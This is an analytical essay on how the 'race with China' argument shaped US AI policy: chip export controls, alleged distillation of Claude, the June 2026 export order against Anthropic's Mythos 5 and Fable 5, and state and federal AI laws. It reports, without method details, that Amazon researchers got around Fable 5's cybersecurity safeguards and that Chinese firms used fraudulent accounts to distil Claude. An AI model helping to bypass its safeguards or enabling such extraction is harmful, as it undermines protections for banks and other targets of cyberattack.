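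Scott gave his approval just before he opened the hearing with Huang. There he said that "there will be a winner" and that the race "is not simply about market share", in effect rejecting Krishnan's measure of it. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Huang and Nvidia's general counsel had testified to two House committees earlier that week, and that John Moolenaar said their testimony showed a disregard for national security that "endangered America's lead in the AI race".

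But Banks and Moolenaar had made the same argument in 2025, when Nvidia won, so the argument does not explain the difference. Since then, Democrats had won control of the next Congress, and Hakeem Jeffries, who was about to become Speaker, promised to work for the provisions. The sponsors cited the Huang affair in their appeals. The White House, which had fought GAIN AI, wrote some of the text on foreign data centres in AI OVERWATCH, though it did not endorse the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Huang affair weakened Nvidia, which had blocked such a bill before, but it did not create the support for AI OVERWATCH, which the Senate had included in the defence bill four months earlier.

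The race argument therefore seems to have been necessary but not sufficient for restricting chip exports. Congress would probably not restrict a profitable American export unless members regarded China as a rival, but that belief was not enough to overcome Nvidia's lobbying in 2025. AI OVERWATCH would change less at first than its supporters' language suggests, because Trump already refuses to sell Blackwell chips to China. The ban would mainly stop him from changing his mind.

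Nvidia's objections to chip tracking have weakened too. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to install software that can track its chips.

### What the controls did to Chinese AI

The controls made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China but did not cut off the supply. Chinese companies rented chips abroad, and Huang told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first restrictions.

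Scarcity may also have changed how Chinese developers work. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after 2022 Chinese research shifted towards ways of doing more with less computing power. They also counted how often programmers copied public code for language models to build on it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese project (about one extra copy every seven weeks) and by 0.012 per American project (about one every 83 weeks).

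The numbers are small, and Jin and colleagues claim only an association. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the first controls and does not offer it in China, which would have given Chinese programmers a reason to work on open models anyway. If the controls also encouraged that work, they helped produce the popular Chinese models that worry supporters of the export version.

It is harder to establish whether the controls also slowed China's best models. Those models have trailed the American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, but nearly all of that period came after the first restrictions, so the average can't show how large the gap would have been without the controls.

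## Decisions on foreign access to frontier models

A government that withholds chips so that China cannot train a frontier model has the same reason to withhold the finished model, but the chip controls did not restrict access to finished models. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still try to steal an American model's weights, or use the model through an office abroad and train its own model on the answers.

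The Biden administration tried to close part of this gap in January 2025. Besides restricting chips, its Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The requirement applied worldwide, with exceptions for companies from the US and 18 close partners. It did not cover models with published weights, and foreigners could still use closed models over the internet, because users never receive the weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

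Anthropic, which had argued for controls on weights and publicly supported the Diffusion Rule, tightened its own sales policy in September 2025. It already refused to sell its model, Claude, in China. Now it also refused to sell to companies anywhere in the world that were more than half owned by companies from China or another country where it did not sell. This excluded, for example, a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Beijing can compel such companies to hand over data, and that they could use Claude to help China's military or distil it into their own models.

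No law required the ban, and an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's willingness to give up that revenue is better evidence that it believes the denial version of the race argument than anything it has told Congress. But the ban also benefited Anthropic by making it harder for competitors to learn from Claude.

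### The distillation accusations

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 it told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek was still trying to do so through disguised connections. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

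Only Anthropic can see its logs, so outsiders can't verify the figures. The figures also count questions and answers, which doesn't show how much any Chinese model learned. DeepSeek, the company that had most alarmed Washington, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic still used the figures to argue for strict chip controls, saying that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

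Critics replied that Anthropic had trained Claude on other people's books without permission, and had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. That makes it awkward for Anthropic to complain, but its accusation may still be true. Kyle Chan doubts that distillation helps Chinese developers much, which is a more useful reply because it concerns how much America loses.

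Distillation was a main subject of testimony to Congress in April 2026. By July, executives of both companies were privately warning Washington that Chinese firms were using it to close the gap, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). Amid talk of banning open-weight models, Jensen Huang of Nvidia published an open letter against such restrictions, arguing that open models were vital to American leadership in technology. Over 100 companies signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

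If a rival can learn from a model's answers, a practice called distillation, the denial version of the race argument supports controlling who may use the model as well as keeping its weights secret. The Commerce Department imposed controls on use in June 2026, though distillation was not the reason it gave.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few companies access to Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic thought it too dangerous to sell to everyone. The first 12 users were American technology and financial companies, which were meant to fix their own systems before hackers got a similar tool. On 9 June Anthropic released the model to selected partners as Mythos 5 and to the public as Fable 5. The public version had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work.

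Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the workaround to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

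A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor and kept the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg, which saw the letter, reported that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign country or "foreign person", wherever that person was.

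The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and it employed many foreigners itself. By 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. According to the National Law Review, this was the first known case of the US using export controls on a particular frontier model.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions he cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department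 had never used this power.

The regulation is an odd basis for Lutnick's order because it concerns particular countries, whereas the order required a licence for everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, including a Canadian in Toronto.

It is also unclear whether anything was exported. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, but someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer and never sees the weights. BIS had long treated cloud computing, which works in a similar way, as a service outside its rules. The department could argue that distillation makes the answers a way to reproduce the model. A good counterargument in Harvard Law Review is that BIS does not count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the US as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

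Lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems were. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the matter.

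The Trump administration had also made its own task harder by abandoning the Diffusion Rule, which would have given BIS a category for model weights. Even that category would not have covered people who only used a model.

Anthropic's objection to the government's order to suspend access was consistent with its earlier argument for controls on weights. Such controls would stop it from handing over the model, which it doesn't do anyway, whereas the order stopped it from serving customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair statutory process. Its critics could still say that a company which had called Mythos too dangerous for the public was badly placed to complain about the government's caution.

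### The reasons officials gave

Reporters who read Lutnick's letter described it differently. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that he had acted because officials feared the models could reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Gizmodo noted that he did not mention cybersecurity or Jassy. The Reuters and Bloomberg descriptions can both be accurate, because the regulation he used covers the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users, and he had to cite that risk to use it. The citation is therefore weak evidence of what worried him.

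Officials were more specific with reporters. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards and Anthropic refused to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

Others blamed the company's attitude. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, wrote that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem. Sources close to Anthropic said the company received no details in the first call and never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been away at a wellness retreat.

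Anthropic's account of the weakness itself has held up fairly well. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that every other model the company tested could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. These included Anthropic's own older and cheaper models and Kimi K2.7, made by Moonshot in China. If so, Chinese users could have got the same result from a domestic model even if Fable 5 had been withheld from them because of this finding.

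Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response was disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Officials may reasonably have feared that a worse weakness would follow, since Anthropic says no developer can rule that out. The government has not published its own assessment.

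### How access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and talks continued for two weeks. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Amodei reduced friction by staying out of the negotiations with the department. Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, met Lutnick instead.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

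Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that it said blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, at the price of refusing more harmless requests. Government researchers tested it. The company also promised to:

- give the government earlier access to its most capable models, and staff to help test them;
- report serious weaknesses and misuse quickly;
- set aside computing power and teams for joint research;
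- work with other developers on a voluntary security standard.

None of these terms concerned the nationality of ordinary users. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed "to proactively detect and address security risks", as quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*.

### China, the safeguards or the quarrel

Some officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos before Amazon found anything. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to get the model. Anthropic then told officials that about 50 more had been added, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom has denied any ties to China.

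Anthropic cut off SK Telecom at the government's request. But according to a Washington Post report, summarised in Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, the company took several days to name the other newcomers, and that delay led officials to start considering export controls. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order.

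The timing is therefore consistent with fear of China as a motive. The evidence from private records is weaker, because all of it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters afterwards. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. A story that the order was coming anyway makes Amazon look less responsible for it. Anthropic says that nobody raised Chinese access in the talks about Fable 5.

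The order was also a strange way to keep a model from China. Anthropic already barred users in China and companies under Chinese control. If officials distrusted another Anthropic partner, they could have had it removed, as they had just done with SK Telecom. Instead, on the Friday afternoon, they asked Anthropic to take the models down for everyone, including Americans.

Officials first asked for a shutdown and turned to export controls only when that failed. They probably chose them more because of the limits on their legal powers than because of China. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. That left few ways to force a company to withdraw a model at once. Export law offered one, but only by restricting foreigners' access. A ban on Chinese users alone would have changed almost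 nothing, but the ban on all foreign users led to the shutdown officials had requested.

Amazon's finding explains the timing much better. The order came a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent and ended once the government had tested a new safeguard from Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the evaluation was done elsewhere in his department. An evaluation finished within a day can't have been very thorough. The phone call probably prompted the order, even if Kessler is right that it was not the formal basis.

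The finding can't easily explain why the response was so severe, but the administration's quarrel with Anthropic might. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic had insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given an American business. Sacks had accused the company of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that suited it. He denied that any of this influenced the June order.

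Some of the record supports him. The same administration had approved the 111 organisations after the quarrel began. It had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards and, according to a source close to Anthropic, had not objected to the release. It settled with the company in 18 days, which officials who wanted to ruin it would be unlikely to do.

OpenAI is an imperfect comparison. Later in June, the administration asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. OpenAI complied, but said that this should not become the normal procedure, and no order followed. The different outcome could mean that the White House treats a friendly company more gently, or it could reflect the fact that Anthropic had not complied with the request it first received. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. Isolating the effect of the quarrel would require a case in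 which a company on good terms with Trump refused a request.

The race argument does not help explain why the administration acted when it did. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that only weeks earlier, Trump had delayed a version of his executive order that would have set up voluntary reporting of new models, because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. He used the speed version of the argument against a much milder measure than the one his Commerce Department then took. Amazon reported its finding between the two decisions, while Trump's view of China presumably stayed the same.

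Officials talked about winning when they relaxed the order, but they could have used the same words to announce almost any outcome. After the partial clearance on 26 June, a department spokesman said that its work had ensured "America remains the global leader in AI". Four days later, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Lutnick said that approving Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

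Most likely, the weakness in the safeguards triggered the order and distrust of Anthropic made officials unwilling to wait. The Pentagon quarrel and the dispute over SK Telecom had both added to that distrust, so fear of China contributed, but the administration would probably have acted without that fear. A public tool for breaking into banks would have alarmed Bessent whatever the hackers' nationality. This account could be overturned if the evaluation Kessler mentioned, or the National Security Agency's requests from before 9 June, turned out to be mainly about Chinese access. Amazon's report would then look more like the occasion for the order than its cause.

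### The race argument against the order

Opponents of the order used the race argument more openly than those who issued it. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that anything that stops the development of technology "is just going to leave the U.S. behind". In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said the order showed that the strategy behind the government's programme for promoting AI exports was no longer relevant to its decisions. Ball was using the export version of the race argument against the people who had championed it. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to other countries' technology.

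Jenkins's worry about speed is the weaker of the two for an interruption of 18 days, because the order stopped Anthropic from selling two models but not from developing the next one. The worry about customers is better founded, because a foreign bank that built its software on Fable 5 lost access to it overnight and has to expect that this could happen again. Chinese developers released strong open-weight models that summer, and nobody can switch those off remotely once a customer has downloaded them. The Internet Governance Project mentions companies adopting one of them, Zhipu's GLM 5.2, but attributes this to its low price, so there is no good evidence yet that the order drove customers away.

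Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. Until then, Trump's executive order lets developers voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before a release, and they know that the government may act against them if they don't. When Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that there were "tools at our disposal". BIS's November rental rule restricts access to computing power but not the use of American models. No second order like the one against Anthropic seems to have become public, but BIS sends such letters confidentially, and the public learned of the first one only because two models became unavailable.

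## Decisions on state and federal AI laws

Trump's officials used an export law against Anthropic in June 2026 partly because Congress had never passed a law on frontier models. California and New York had passed such laws, and legislators elsewhere were trying to do the same. Opponents of these laws have relied heavily, and with mixed success, on the speed version of the race argument, which holds that domestic rules let China overtake the US.

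### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have let the attorney general hold developers liable if their models caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

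Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Opponents warned that it would give China the lead. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had raised $230 million, argued more generally in Fortune (2024) that it would harm American innovation.

The state Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. Wiener softened it in August on the industry's advice. It then passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate again by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate cast eight more votes against the milder bill, so the campaign against it may have had some effect. But six more senators voted in August than in May, so most of the new opponents may have missed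 the first vote.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention China or any other foreign country. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", and that it applied regardless of whether people used a model in risky settings or with sensitive data. He came closest to the race argument when he noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. But that is mostly a worry about California, since a developer's move to Texas would hurt the state without helping China.

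Many people didn't believe Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom had warned of its "chilling effect" weeks earlier and would hardly have signed a broader one. Thezvi suspected that the real reasons were lobbying, worry about the industry or Newsom's presidential ambitions. He may be right, but Newsom is unlikely to have hidden a fear of China. It was a respectable reason for a veto, and Newsom brought up national security himself, to insist that California had a role in it.

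### Nine decisions compared

| Decision | Who used the speed version | Stated reasons | Outcome | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Opponents of the bill | It covers only large models and ignores how people use them | Newsom vetoed it | Lobbying; worry about California's industry; Newsom's ambitions |
| Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Trump's advisers, mostly afterwards | Barriers to innovation | Trump repealed it | A campaign promise; a general reversal of Biden's orders |
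| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Trade groups, lobbyists and advertisers | Differing state laws slow companies down | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Senators' wish to protect state powers and consumers |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The White House | "Dominance in this global race" | The White House adopted it | Officials' existing dislike of regulation |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Companies opposed to state laws in general | Openness about catastrophic risks | Newsom signed it | It was milder than SB 1047 |
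| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | David Sacks | Fifty sets of rules endanger America's lead | Trump signed it, but states kept passing laws | Requests from industry; Congress's refusal to act |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Companies and the White House, against state laws in general | Safety duties for large developers | Governor Hochul signed it | It resembled California's law |
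| Utah's HB 286, early 2026 | The White House, against state laws in general | The White House called it "unfixable" | It failed in the state Senate | Party loyalty; the threat to federal money |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | The White House and trade groups, against state laws in general | Safety reports from developers | It became law | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it |

### Trump's orders

Trump and his staff made three of these decisions without needing anyone's vote, and each time they did what the speed version recommends.

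The race argument probably didn't cause the repeal of Biden's order, which had required AI companies to report basic safety information. Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump then revoked it along with dozens of Biden's other orders, most of which had nothing to do with AI. A few days later he told officials to change any remaining policies that might hold AI back, this time citing American leadership as the reason.

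The contest with China was much more prominent in the AI Action Plan, which the White House titled "Winning the Race". Homeland Security Newswire notes that the plan proposed cutting red tape and other barriers to innovation, and deleting references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks. Those deletions would not help an American company beat a Chinese one, so the White House had other motives for at least part of the plan.

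The order of 11 December 2025 was politically riskier. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also threatened to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws his officials considered "onerous". Democrats and some of his MAGA supporters objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Sacks later said the administration was responding to 50 state regimes that "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", as quoted in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The administration presumably cared about the result, since it risked annoying its own supporters, but it may have cared because technology companies had asked for relief rather than because of the race with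 China.

In the spring of 2026, Trump delayed the order on voluntary reporting of new models, which is better evidence that the argument influences him. He soon signed a version of the order, so the argument may have delayed it by a few weeks or weakened its text.

The December order could not repeal any state law, and Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission instead proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Justice Department also sued over the Colorado law, as did Musk's company xAI, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The new version relies on notices to the public,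 and Butler's group says it lacks many of the original's safety and testing requirements.

When Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the original law in 2024, he warned that it could hamper innovation in the state, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The lawsuits probably helped him get a change he already wanted, so Colorado's retreat is less of a success for Washington than it looks.

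### Votes in Congress and the states

Opponents of regulation have done worse with legislators. The House passed the ten-year ban on state AI laws on 22 May 2025, but the ban was one clause in a large budget bill that members supported or opposed for many other reasons. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July.

The ban was less unpopular than the vote of 99 to 1 suggests. Nearly all the senators who had wanted it must have voted to remove it, presumably because they saw it had lost. The negotiations before the vote would therefore be better evidence of whom the argument persuaded. AP credits Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, with a large part in stopping the ban. Republican leaders tried again to pass it later that year, in the annual defence bill, and failed.

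Someone who strongly wanted the US to beat China in AI could still have opposed the ban, because it would have blocked state rules for ten years without replacing them with federal ones.

In September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. He signed it even though DeepSeek's release of R1 in the meantime had made the warning about China more convincing. The simplest explanation is that SB 53 required less of developers. For example, Wiener had dropped the requirement that they be able to shut their models down. Experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto, including Li, had also recommended more transparency.

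New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act within about ten days of Trump's order against state AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, in May 2026. By September, Illinois also had a frontier safety law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

OpenAI's support is striking because it had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked the White House in 2025 for relief from state rules. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, now spoke of "reverse federalism". He told reporters that if a few big states agreed on the same rules, they would "de facto create a national standard", Axios reported. OpenAI was still worried about China but had apparently found a kind of state law it could accept, which suggests that its earlier objection had more to do with the burden of regulation than with competition with China.

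Companies also lost when they did object. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Utah is the exception. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed a bill much like the laws that passed elsewhere. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

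The senators had reason to take that letter seriously whatever they believed about China, because it came from a president of their own party who was threatening to cut off broadband money. The bill does not seem to have hurt Fiefia politically. He beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to introduce the bill again.

### Preemption after the midterms

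In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise in the House. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but would still let them regulate how people use it. In return, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. A violation could cost them up to $1 million a day.

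House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying the act would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI". He cited American leadership as a reason to regulate, but the act would also spare companies various state rules.

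Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan announced that she would change the clause on state laws to "floor preemption", which would let states set stricter rules than the federal law but not weaker ones. For instance, if Congress required incident reports within 15 days, a state could require them within five. Lau and colleagues write that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

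State officials of both parties want to keep their power to regulate AI. Twenty-six attorneys general asked Congress in September for federal safety standards that would leave state laws in place (Crowell & Moring's *State AG News*, 2026). The National Governors Association made a similar request on 22 November, proposing that the federal government handle national and international risks and that states govern uses of AI in areas they already oversee (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

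A federal floor would let states set stricter rules, so it would not give companies the single standard they have asked for. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained of laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the data they need to do so. He also worried about the cost to small businesses. Neither complaint depends on China, although his association had warned in 2021 that antitrust bills endangered national security.

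The association's estimate of the benefits of preemption is also about the domestic economy. Its chief economist calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based on his assumption that preemption would speed up the adoption of AI. He didn't estimate preemption's effect on the American lead in AI.

### Why nine cases can't settle it

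Trump's administration acted on the speed version of the argument, while most legislatures that voted on it did not. The nine cases fit two explanations. One is that people who already dislike regulation use the argument to justify their decisions, and it has little effect on anyone else. The other is that it persuades only a few people at a time, which may be enough in the White House, where one man decides, but not in a legislature.

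The nine decisions also amount to fewer than nine independent tests. Trump's three came from one administration with one outlook, so they count for little more than one test. The legislators of California, New York and Illinois worked on similar bills and could copy one another.

The way the decisions in the table were selected is a bigger problem. They are well known because they were contested to the end, while a bill that fails in committee gets little attention. Schruers's association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. If the race argument stopped only one in twenty of the other 1,003, it stopped about 50 bills, far more than the table contains. But most state bills on any subject fail, so these totals don't show whether the race argument stopped any of them.

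Whether a bill passed also doesn't show how much an argument changed it before the vote. The laws that passed are mostly about disclosure, and legislators may have left out stricter duties because they feared a veto, a lawsuit or the loss of federal money. Texas might be an example. The first draft of its AI law, from December 2024, resembled Colorado's original act. Trump issued his order on American leadership a month later, and the law that took effect in 2026 is much narrower. The order may have contributed to the change, but Texas Republicans had their own reasons to prefer a lighter law.

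A researcher could do better by collecting every state bill on frontier models, including those that failed, and recording what each would have required, who controlled the legislature and how often opponents mentioned China. Even this could overstate the argument's effect, because opponents probably mention China most when fighting the strictest bills, which would fail more often anyway. The most useful evidence would come from pairs of similar bills in similar states, where lobbyists used the China argument against only one of the two bills.

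### Whether rules at home cost the lead

The case for light regulation is serious. In June 2026, Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Senator Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. Vice President Vance feared that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." If the lead is that short and losing it would be that bad, even a modest delay from regulation is worth avoiding.

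In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri accepts the goal of national security and asks whether deregulation serves it. He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every month gained by moving faster is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that this view depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes the country safer.

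Abiri counters the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He considers it foolish to give up lasting safety for a lead that disappears within months. But the same figures can support Sacks, because a small lead is easier to lose. If the race is to AGI, the lead needs to last only until somebody builds it, but in ordinary competition Abiri is right that moving a few months faster gains little.

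On the second assumption, Abiri relies largely on research into environmental rules. One review he cites found that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. His claim that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" is an overstatement, since both companies also had generous subsidies. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because a car company can absorb a six-month delay, while in AI six months is most of the lead Sacks describes.

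However, the state laws that have passed would not cause anything like that delay. A developer can publish a safety plan while its next model trains, and it reports incidents only after they happen. None of these laws imposes a moratorium or a long licensing process.

Abiri's third objection is that the models themselves are dangerous. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier at first, then biological weapons, and eventually to leave people with AGI they can't control. American rules could help even though they don't bind Chinese developers, who could release equally dangerous models. If American models lead by seven months or so, new dangers will usually appear in them first, and the rules could give the country that much time to prepare.

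Few people defend the Regulation Sacrifice as absolutely as Abiri states it. Even the White House called for protections for children in its March 2026 proposal for a federal law. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, came close when he said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI not quite doing what people intend).

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay that Homeland Security Newswire published in 2026, also rejects the idea of a race that America must win at all costs, both as a description and as a guide to action. The second criticism is stronger than the first, because China is competing for markets and military power, but a government can accept that without putting winning above everything else.

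Regulation might even help the United States compete with China. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and Navrina Singh made a similar point about customers' trust. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) also argues that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI. It cites Matt Sheehan's comparison of America to a speedboat towing China, which has perhaps a tenth of America's computing power, as a water skier. The comparison exaggerates China's dependence, because Chinese developers also do their own research, so an American slowdown would probably still shrink the lead.

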